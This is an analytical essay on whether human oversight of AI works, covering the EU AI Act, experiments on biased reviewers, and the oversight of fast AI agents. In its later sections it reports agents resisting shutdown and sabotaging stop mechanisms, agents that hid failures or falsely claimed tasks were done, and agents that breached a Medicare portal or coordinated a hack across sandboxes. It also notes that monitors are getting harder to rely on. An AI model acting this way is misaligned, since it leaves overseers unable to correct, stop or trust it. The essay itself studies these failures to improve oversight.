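The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory, generic one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women over men. The fair AI removed this bias, but the generic AI reversed it and also led to discrimination against Italians. A warning and a human decision-maker were therefore not enough to correct the system's bias.

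Yet the professionals often rejected the AI's recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that even when the AI graded an applicant two points higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI completely. They overrode the recommendations partly to suit their own preferences, with Germans tending to favour Germans and Italians tending to favour Italians. A biased system can evidently influence the outcome even when reviewers often ignore it, and their overrides can introduce other biases.

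The experiment is large and used people who do this kind of work, but it tested them as decision-makers with an AI adviser. They weren't asked to look for discrimination, and their pay depended on picking good performers. An overseer who was clearly told to look for bias and had figures on all the decisions taken together might do better. However, the pay resembled the incentives in a real company. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines.

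Green describes similar problems outside the laboratory. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges made the opposite mistake and often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A score covers only some of what a judge must consider, so she may have good reasons to depart from it, but that hardly explains the racial difference. But staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, successfully overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

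### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to explain why oversight works in some places and not in others. They start from the aim of reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system's behaviour or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work, or an objection that managers always ignore, gives her none.
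- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. Someone who overrides a university admissions system because it ranks people of colour highly has the other three but not this one.

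The first three conditions make a person morally responsible for what happens, so the researchers summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, it would be unfair to blame an overseer who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to act.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act mainly address overseers' power and knowledge. They do less to address overseers' intentions, which can go wrong even when the overseer is conscientious. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in the ranking. If she can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable, her duties conflict. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment faced much the same conflict.

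The EDPS adopts the four conditions but makes organisations responsible for creating them. It wants employers to give overseers enough time, decent working conditions, suitable training and protection from reprisals when they override a system. Its example of failure is Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Under the rules, advisers had causal power because they could change the category. But they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes, which left advisers in those offices with almost no causal power in practice.

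The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. A reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion can examine the reasoning but may simply agree with it. The two are less likely to make the same errors if they decide independently. Where there are too many decisions to review, an organisation can check a sample, but this usually happens after the decisions have taken effect and does not help people outside the sample.

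These conditions help explain why oversight has failed. They are less useful for predicting that it will succeed, because the definitions require "sufficient" power and knowledge without setting a level. An employer can confirm that a recruiter has an override button, a training certificate and twenty minutes per file, but can't tell whether these are sufficient without measuring how many errors she catches.

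### Who should have to prove that oversight works?

Green proposes that government agencies prove human oversight works before they use an algorithm. In the first of two stages, an agency would justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses, including police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the system was. For other uses, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgement. A reliable algorithm could make routine predictions largely by itself, while an unreliable one would have no part in decisions that need a lot of individual judgement.

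If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. It could go ahead only if the tests suggested that the officials made better decisions with the algorithm and could oversee it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018.

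Under this proposal, a welfare agency that wanted to use software to detect fraud would have to give officers old files with known outcomes, compare their decisions with and without the software, publish the results and obtain approval. It could not simply appoint an officer to confirm each accusation.

Green doubts that better training and design could make this unnecessary. One reason is that policies require both consistency and discretion without setting which takes priority. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but upheld the sentence before it because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. Green also argues that even excellent oversight could do harm by making an unjust system look acceptable and shifting responsibility for it to front-line staff.

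Those who want to fix individual oversight consider this too pessimistic. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and point to cases in which operators did find a system's errors. They also describe a system that produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. The system proceeds if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. For certain tasks, people choosing from such a set made more accurate decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers need work they find meaningful and motivating, and gives interface designers guidance on how to provide it.

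The Joint Research Centre is closer to Green on this point. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), its summary of the experiment, calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that continuously monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data on their own possible biases. The EDPS presents a related idea from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who would design oversight assuming that overseers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate its supervisors, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well the oversight works.

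The evidence favours Green on who should bear the burden of proof, because reviewers sometimes help a great deal and sometimes do harm, and nobody can tell which from their job descriptions. But the evidence doesn't support a general presumption that people make things worse, because they did well when they knew more than the AI. Green's tests would also show which repairs work, so the two sides disagree less about testing than about systems that Green thinks no testing could justify.

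Tests before adoption may not show how well officials catch errors in their daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. An agency's own trial could be artificial too, because an official who knows she is being tested may be more careful than she is on a Friday afternoon with 60 files left. Green therefore also wants monitoring after adoption.

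An agency could do much of this cheaply. It could estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points by adding 100 files with known errors to the normal workload and withdrawing them before they affected anyone. It could estimate the false-override rate by having a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the first result. That sample would need to be larger, perhaps 1,000 correct decisions, because a difference of only a point or two in this rate may separate a helpful reviewer from a harmful one. For loans and job applications with no agreed right answer, the agency could still check whether the decision changes when a second reviewer gets the same file or when only the applicant's name is different.

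## What changes when the system is an agent?

Most rules on human oversight suit a system that produces one result at a time, such as a credit score, for a person who has time to think about it. The AI Act refers to a system's output, and Canada's directive and Article 22 of the GDPR refer to a decision. Singapore's framework for agents is the main exception. An AI agent reaches its result through a series of actions, and many of them have effects before there is any result to review.

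*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes how the overseer's job has grown. Someone overseeing a risk score had one number to check. A chatbot's user has to judge long texts or code that may have no correct version to compare them with. An agent's user must also follow its plans, the tools it chooses and the data it passes to them, which pile up faster than anyone can read. Checking only the finished work misses some kinds of error, and testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions because developers build agents to find their own way through a task. Somebody therefore has to supervise the agent while it runs.

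### How many people would it take to approve every action?

Suppose the employer with the job-screening agent now receives 2,000 applications a day. The agent takes ten actions on each one, including opening the file, extracting the work history, looking up a qualification, updating the database and finally sending an email. A recruiter must approve every action and needs 30 seconds each time.

*2,000 × 10 × 30 seconds = 600,000 seconds, or about 167 hours*

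That would take 21 full-time reviewers an eight-hour day without breaks, with each approving about 950 actions.

The 167 hours come to five minutes per application. In five minutes a recruiter could read a short CV and decide for herself, so the employer might need as many people with the agent as without it. She would probably decide better, too, because she would see the whole file at once instead of in ten fragments. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that effective oversight can cost so much that it removes the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

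The employer could tell its reviewers to work faster. At five seconds per action, four people would be enough, but each would approve 5,000 actions a day and could probably check very little. A much more realistic option is to have them approve only the emails, which at 30 seconds each would take about 17 hours, or slightly more than two people's time. But the email is the last of the ten actions. If the agent misread the work history in the second, the reviewer would see a well-written rejection with a plausible reason, and 30 seconds is probably too short to find the mistake.

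### Approval fatigue and fading skill

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for the user's approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of these requests. The company calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

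With 93 per cent of requests approved, a request changes what happens only about one time in 14. Like any agreement rate, this isn't proof that users are careless, but someone who has approved thirteen requests with no ill effect has little reason to study the next one. Heavy use makes this worse, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it.

Many people stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic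 concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop"), which doesn't necessarily mean they have given up oversight.

This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). A user who wants her program finished will interrupt for these reasons even if she would not notice an action that harms somebody else. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

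Overseers can recover from fatigue by resting, but they may not regain lost skill so easily. Mitchell and her co-authors sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes over work that kept its user's judgement in practice, so the user has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or doubt what she reads. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators in 1983, but those operators had usually learned to run the plant by hand first. Someone who learns a job alongside an agent may never acquire the skill. For example, a recruiter who joined last year might have approved thousands of rankings without ever choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs.

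Even experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes the tests. They are especially likely to rely too much on agents when working slightly outside their own field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make future agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, agents trained on those approvals will produce more confident summaries and leave out more details that might make someone hesitate. They consider this mechanism likely but don't measure it.

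Others would say that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that she is supposed to authorise, often several steps into a plan she hasn't followed. That difference is real, but the evidence of lasting harm to people's abilities is limited. It includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows how a recruiter's judgement changes over two years of supervising an agent. The argument about approval fatigue is stronger because it depends only on the familiar fact that people pay less attention to requests they nearly always grant.

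### Stopping and undoing

An employer that stops requiring approvals depends on somebody stopping the agent in time. Suppose it runs 20 copies of the screening agent, and each takes an action every three seconds. Together they process 40 applications a minute and finish the day's 2,000 in 50 minutes. Even if the stop button works perfectly, a supervisor may need five minutes to notice a problem and press it. By then the agents will have processed another 200 applications, and most of those applicants will have received a rejection.

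Gardhouse and colleagues identify a separate problem with kill switches, which shut a system down when certain events occur. Someone must specify those events beforehand, but agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. A human supervisor doesn't need a complete list of these events, but she has to recognise trouble. This may be difficult if an agent's reasoning is unclear to her or if several agents are passing work to one another.

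They also doubt that rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier safe state, will always be possible. The employer can restore its applicant database from last night's copy, but it can't unsend 200 emails. Restoring the database might even make things worse, because 200 people who believe they have been rejected would then be recorded as undecided. Stopping an agent partway through a task has similar risks. If it was moving an interview from one candidate to another, it may have cancelled the first appointment and not yet offered the second.

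Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 rests on the naive assumptions that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting and reversing its actions is technically feasible. Even if they are right about a particular agent, the provider of a high-risk system must still comply with the article. But the words "as appropriate and proportionate" give the provider some room to argue that an imperfect stop button is good enough.

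Gardhouse and colleagues also criticize the Act's rules for deployers. They argue that providers must design and explain oversight measures, but nothing clearly obliges deployers to put them into practice. This may be too pessimistic, because deployers are expected under Article 26 to carry out the measures the provider indicates. But an agent that works all night may need staff to monitor it overnight, and a deployer could well argue that a general duty to follow instructions doesn't extend to hiring them.

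The provider may not know enough to write good instructions. A company that sells a recruitment agent often builds it on another company's AI model, and must explain the limits of a system whose core it didn't make. Gardhouse and colleagues think the information the Act requires from model developers is too general for this purpose.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review by Zhu and Cai (2026), warns against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". In the research it covers, the evidence that developers had expanded what agents can do was stronger than the evidence that anyone could check whether the agents did it properly.

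### Harm that no single step reveals

In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office vending machine. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the agent competently found suppliers for drinks the staff wanted and adjusted its stock. It also gave discounts when employees asked for them and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. By the end of the month the business had lost money. A manager reviewing each sale might have approved most of them, because shops do give discounts. The problem was the pattern of discounts and below-cost sales, which she would have needed the accounts to see.

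The same thing can happen with errors. Suppose the screening agent gets each action right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten actions on an application are right is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent. Roughly 190 of the day's 2,000 applications would therefore contain a mistake, even though only 1 per cent of actions are wrong. A reviewer who checked 950 actions would have about nine or ten wrong ones to find among 940 right ones, and people are bad at spotting such rare errors.

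In practice, one mistake by an agent can lead to others. If the agent reads "2016" as "2010" in a work history, it will find a six-year gap, lower the applicant's score and write an email about continuity of experience. Each of these steps follows sensibly from the one before, so a reviewer who asks only whether the next step makes sense will approve them all.

An agent can also cause harm without making a mistake. It might search the web for an applicant's name, find her posts on a forum for parents of disabled children, summarise them in a note about her availability, and use the note in its ranking. The employer might have allowed web searches, notes and rankings separately without considering how an agent could combine them.

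When agents direct other agents, the person at the top sees even less. One agent may divide a task among others, which report back to it. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures that arise when an agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it needs itself. They also cite research in which agents hid their failures from those above them, for example by fabricating files or by substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. A recruiter who reads only the coordinating agent's summary couldn't notice either problem.

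Authority also becomes harder to trace. Suppose the recruiter asks for people who will stay with the company, and the coordinating agent tells a second agent to exclude anyone who has changed jobs twice in five years. No human gave that instruction. Anthropic notes that the second agent receives it where a user's instruction would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. The draft EU guidelines would treat such linked agents as one system when deciding whether they are high-risk, but this doesn't let the overseer see what the agents tell each other.

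A supervising agent may help, though perhaps not everywhere. In a second vending experiment, Anthropic used better models and oversight tools, including another agent acting as chief executive. Results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

### What the incidents of 2026 show about detection

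In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
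| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

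Whatever supervision the agent had in June, OpenAI found the breach through a later review of billions of test and training runs, when it was too late to stop it. The company told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, so the harm appears to have been limited. A supervisor who learned of a more damaging breach after 54 days would also have been too late to stop it.

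People caused much of the remaining delay. Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and nine more before the news reached the prime minister's office. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Oversight rules focus on the moment when a person notices a problem, but in this case no action followed outside the company for four weeks after that moment.

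Services Australia also had no overseer to turn to, because it had neither bought nor run the agent. Article 14 and most of the other texts give the power to stop a system to the organisation that uses it. Zhu and Cai argue that people and institutions affected by an agent may have had no part in giving it its task, and so need separate channels to be informed, object and obtain a remedy. Services Australia had no working channel of this kind for 83 days.

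In July, many OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how they did it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026). Each ran in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, but they communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

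Someone watching one of those sandboxes would have seen only one agent. To recognise that the agents were working together, she would have needed a reason to think they were in contact, and would then have had to compare her agent with hundreds of others. Even afterwards, the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises forming an independent view of what the agents had done. Few companies that deploy agents could arrange such an inquiry.

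After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their agents had also hacked companies, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Testers had mistakenly given those agents access to the internet. In these cases, oversight first failed when people set up the tests, before the agents had done anything a supervisor could watch.

These incidents show that companies with more expertise and better access than almost any deployer can take weeks to discover what their agents have done. They don't show how often an ordinary business's agent will do something similar, because all of these agents were running in companies' own tests or training, and the one in the Medicare case lacked the safeguards that public models usually have.

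Detection may also be getting harder. Because people can't read everything that agents do, developers increasingly use software monitors, often other AI models, to review agents' actions and written reasoning and block or report anything suspicious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's tests of the most advanced models before their release. They find that many of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

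This finding concerns how easily monitors can catch bad behaviour, not how often it occurs, so an agent could become harder to monitor while behaving better. But a human overseer who relies on a monitor to decide where to look will miss the bad behaviour it misses. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, so she may not know how much she is missing.

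### How much agent work needs close oversight?

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. The vast majority were low-risk, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. An agent that reformats a spreadsheet needs no more oversight than a person who checks the result afterwards and can restore the old version.

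A lot of this work is also easy to check. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions, and programmers can run tests and compare each changed line with the earlier version. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow programming agent with these checks may be easier to verify than a more capable agent that navigates an online account by looking at the screen. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user can often see the result quickly.

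On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than its users interrupted it. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Some of the decline in supervision is probably due to people learning that they can leave an agent alone with certain jobs.

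This evidence is a good reason not to require approval for every action, but it is weaker evidence about the cases that oversight laws mainly address. The figures come from one company, which used its own model for the classification. Because Anthropic examined the customers' agents one action at a time, it couldn't see harm that arises only when actions are combined, such as the discounts at the vending machine. Human involvement was also less common in harder tasks. Humans had some involvement in 67 per cent of actions in the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent in the simplest.

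The average is also a poor guide to a particular agent. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. If the screening agent emails rejections to 1,900 of its 2,000 job applicants, then by that standard 1,900 of its 20,000 daily actions are irreversible. That is 9.5 per cent, about twelve times the average.

Judging an agent by its task can mislead in the same way. Researching medical spending sounds like low-stakes work that a person could check by reading the finished report, but the Medicare agent was doing this research when it entered the portal. An organisation that relaxes its oversight because a task is harmless also assumes that the agent can't do much besides the task.

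## Which meanings of oversight can be met for AI agents?

A company can nearly always name a person who is responsible for an AI agent, and it can usually make the agent wait for approval before a few chosen actions. It can rarely have someone approve everything the agent does, or watch a fast agent closely enough to step in before harm occurs. Whether it can stop the agent safely depends mostly on how engineers structured the agent's work beforehand.

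### Approval of every action

This is one of the easier requirements to meet technically. When an agent sends an email, its language model produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles the interruption of dangerous systems, identifies this program as the place to impose a halt, because conventional measures work on it whatever the model produces. Engineers can make the program hold every request until a person confirms it.

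The number of requests makes it difficult for a person to approve every action. The recruitment agent described above would need 21 full-time reviewers. Approving every action is realistic for an agent that takes only a few actions a day, if a person can judge each one without following the rest of the task. An agent that proposes new pump settings to a waterworks engineer twice a day would qualify, but few companies buy agents for such work.

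### Approval of plans and chosen actions

Approval of selected actions is much more practical, provided that the agent can't get around it. Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model "do not delete files" is only a suggestion, which it may ignore after a malicious message or for no obvious reason. An agent that summarises emails should have a connection that lets it read the inbox but not send or delete anything. The program that makes payments should likewise require a person's confirmation for each one.

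Someone also has to decide which actions need human approval. Nannini and colleagues consider a rule such as "all financial actions require approval" too coarse, because it treats a small routine payment like a large transfer that only just clears sanctions screening. They want the system to calculate the risk of each action as it arises, using signals such as the model's confidence. This would spare people many unnecessary approval requests, but software would then decide when to ask a person, and nobody would see the actions whose risk it underestimated. A company could reasonably use fixed rules for its most serious actions and calculated risk for the others.

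Nannini and colleagues propose that when an agent is waiting for a person to approve an action, only the steps that depend on that action should be suspended. A travel agent waiting for approval of a flight could still look up visa rules, but shouldn't book a hotel for dates that may change. Once the answer arrives, the system should check the dependent steps again, since the hotel may have filled up.

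Approving a plan lets the person see the whole task at once, but agents revise their plans as they work. Someone who approves "compare three suppliers and order from the cheapest" hasn't decided what should happen if the cheapest one wants full payment in advance. The approval is only useful if the plan contains limits that a program can enforce, such as a maximum price and a list of suppliers, and the agent has to ask again before going beyond them.

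Neither kind of approval catches harm from agent actions that nobody thought to restrict. A security survey that Nannini and colleagues cite found that current defences don't prevent agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold.

### Live monitoring with power to intervene

An overseer needs time as well as power and knowledge. Gaube and colleagues point out that she has to learn about a problem early enough for an intervention to work.

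With agents, that time is often very short. Perez cites a study in which a simple automated monitor detected 94.7 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A supervisor would have about 11 seconds to read the warning, understand it and respond if the agent takes a step every three seconds, like those in the recruitment example, but 37 minutes if it takes a step every ten minutes. The monitor could therefore make live oversight feasible for the slow agent but be nearly useless for the fast one, unless the fast agent pauses automatically at each alarm.

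Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact. A supervisor might receive every message the agents exchange and still not see what they are doing together.

### A stop that leaves a safe state

Suppose an agent is switching the insurance on a firm's delivery vans. It cancels the old policy, pays a new insurer and then registers the vans under the new policy. If a supervisor presses stop after the first step, the agent halts immediately and leaves the vans uninsured. Stopping is safe only before the first step or after the last. Perez describes the same problem in process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

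Changing the order of the steps helps here. If the agent buys the new policy before it cancels the old one, stopping it halfway leaves the vans insured twice, which wastes some money but endangers nobody. Someone has to think of this beforehand, though, and an agent that plans its own work may choose the other order.

Engineers can also give each step a way back. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies to agents an old database method called the saga, which breaks a long transaction into small steps and pairs each one with an action that compensates for it. If the *T*s are the steps and the *C*s their compensations, a stop after step *k* produces this sequence:

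*T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁*

A compensation makes up for a step without erasing it. For example, the old insurer might reinstate the cancelled policy, but at a higher price. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions by whether a system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. It also warns that undoing one agent's work is harder when other agents have been acting at the same time. If a second agent has already sent the vans out relying on the new policy, cancelling that policy could leave them on the road uninsured.

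The agent shouldn't have to work out the compensations for itself. *RAC* notes that frameworks that simply ask a language model to undo failed operations rely on it to infer the necessary details, and that mistakes become more likely as retries complicate the task's record.

Staged commitment is another method, in which the agent prepares its outside actions but doesn't release them until the whole set has passed a check. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, states the rule formally:

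*commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)*

The system may commit a transaction *T* only if it is valid under the current constraints *C* (the user's wishes, the agent's authority, and policy), the external effects *E* are still on hold, and the system can restore the local state *W* and *D*. In the insurance example, the cancellation and the payment would both wait in a queue. A supervisor who stopped the agent at this stage could discard the queue before anything reached either insurer.

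Staging shortens the dangerous period but doesn't eliminate it. The agent can't register the vans until the new insurer has issued a policy number, so it has to take at least one real action before the others. Once an effect has left the system, *Cordon* can only audit or compensate for it.

An agent may also be stopped when nobody knows whether its last action succeeded. If it has sent a payment and the bank hasn't replied, it may pay the insurer twice when restarted. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and run continuously, describes this kind of duplicated, irreversible action. *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks any automatic repeat until the system has enough evidence of what happened. Such precautions seem to be uncommon, since *Always-On Agents* found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it analysed.

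The stop also has to work when the agent doesn't cooperate. Perez reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with over 100,000 trials of 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Putting the instruction in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial. In a set of realistic and harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

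Perez concludes that stopping an agent must rely on controls the agent can't alter, such as revoking its passwords or cutting its connection. But if the company revokes the agent's access to the insurers, the agent can no longer reinstate the old policy. A safe stop therefore needs a separate program, with its own access, to complete or reverse what the agent has started.

Someone also has to be willing and entitled to use the stop control. In February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. An agent's supervisor has a harder decision, because the danger is less visible and stopping may do damage. Perez criticises Article 14 of the AI Act for requiring a means of stopping the system without specifying who may order a stop or on what evidence. Article 26 partly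 settles who may order one, since deployers must give overseers the necessary authority, but the Act leaves the question of evidence to the provider's instructions and the company's own procedures.

Perez also had two language models classify reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for agents, and mostly clear authority to act for harms such as deepfakes and fraud. For agents, then, engineering the stop deserves attention first.

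### Understanding the system and interpreting it correctly

Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has up to *kⁿ* possible sequences of actions. With ten tools and ten steps, that is ten billion sequences, too many for any provider to test or any overseer to learn.

Article 14 requires overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. They therefore need to know which tools it has, which tasks it does badly and what it has done, but they don't need to predict every sequence of actions.

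Even this modest understanding depends on good records. To interpret a rejection, an overseer has to find out why the agent switched plans, or which early search influenced a late decision. According to Nannini and colleagues, current agent frameworks don't produce records that meet the AI Act's traceability requirement. They add that agents have reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't, so a log of the agent's own account isn't enough. The company has to check independently whether, for example, an email was sent or a file still exists.

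More records don't necessarily help an overseer understand an agent. Baum and colleagues say oversight fails if a system produces a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read. An overseer can probably understand an agent well enough if it has a small, fixed set of tools, independent records and a display that shows patterns across many tasks. If the agent finds new tools or delegates work to other agents, the provider can't describe its limits in advance, and the overseer has little chance of knowing them.

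### Final human determination

Leaving grave decisions to a human is feasible with agents because such decisions are usually rare. The agent can gather documents and draft options, as long as it cannot carry out the decision itself. A doctor or judge then decides, with enough time and access to the original file.

An agent can undermine the decision without making it. Suppose a clinic's agent looks for savings and cancels a backup service on Monday. On Tuesday it asks a manager for permission to delete some old patient records, which it describes as duplicates. She agrees because she believes that a copy exists. The deletion is irreversible only because the agent cancelled the backup service, which nobody had classified as a grave decision. Final determination therefore requires a person to check the facts that make a decision grave, and the company has to keep agents from changing those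 facts.

Emergencies in which waiting for a person would itself cause the harm raise the same problem for agents as for automatic brakes.

### Contestation afterwards

An agent's speed doesn't prevent this kind of review, because the reviewer only looks at cases that people bring. She needs the agent's records and the power to change the result. As with other automated decisions, the right to review is of little use if the result can't be reversed or if, as in the Medicare breach, the people affected don't know what happened.

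Baum and colleagues separate the technical requirements from the institutional ones. A company can keep excellent records and still give outsiders no recognised right to see them or demand an answer. They also argue that a person is still entitled to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning. In practice, the reviewer should then decide the case afresh, since she can't defend reasons that nobody knows.

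Contestation can also conflict with privacy, because a record detailed enough to explain every action may contain much personal data about other people.

### An identifiable responsible person

An organization can formally meet this requirement by naming someone on a form. It is harder to decide whether it is fair to hold that person responsible for something she neither foresaw nor controlled.

Baum and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for harm an AI agent causes, in a limited sense they call strict moral answerability. The person who sets an agent to work owes those it harms an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If she took sensible precautions and the harm was unforeseeable, she still has to answer for it but has a good excuse against blame. The agent's provider may also have to answer if the agent exceeded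 limits she had set properly. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, so a company that uses an agent can't reduce its own answerability by showing that the provider is answerable too.

This works less well for a chain of agents from different companies. Baum and colleagues do not cover such systems, and Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act's categories almost entirely exclude the operators of outside tools that an agent selects while running. Making too many people responsible is also a risk. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Perez warns that a front-line overseer without real control can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for everyone else.

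### Anticipatory oversight and the Dagstuhl layers

Much of the oversight that works for AI agents happens before they act. In their September 2026 account of anticipatory oversight, Baum and colleagues develop this into a continuing practice. The person responsible for an agent writes a "normative agenda" that covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand control back. After the agent has worked for a while, she compares what it did with the agenda and revises the agenda.

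Their example is the researcher whose agent handles her correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. After a week she sees that it mostly turned away students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She had never written down that students come first, since no single refusal had made her think of it. She adds this to the agenda, and the agent then follows the new version.

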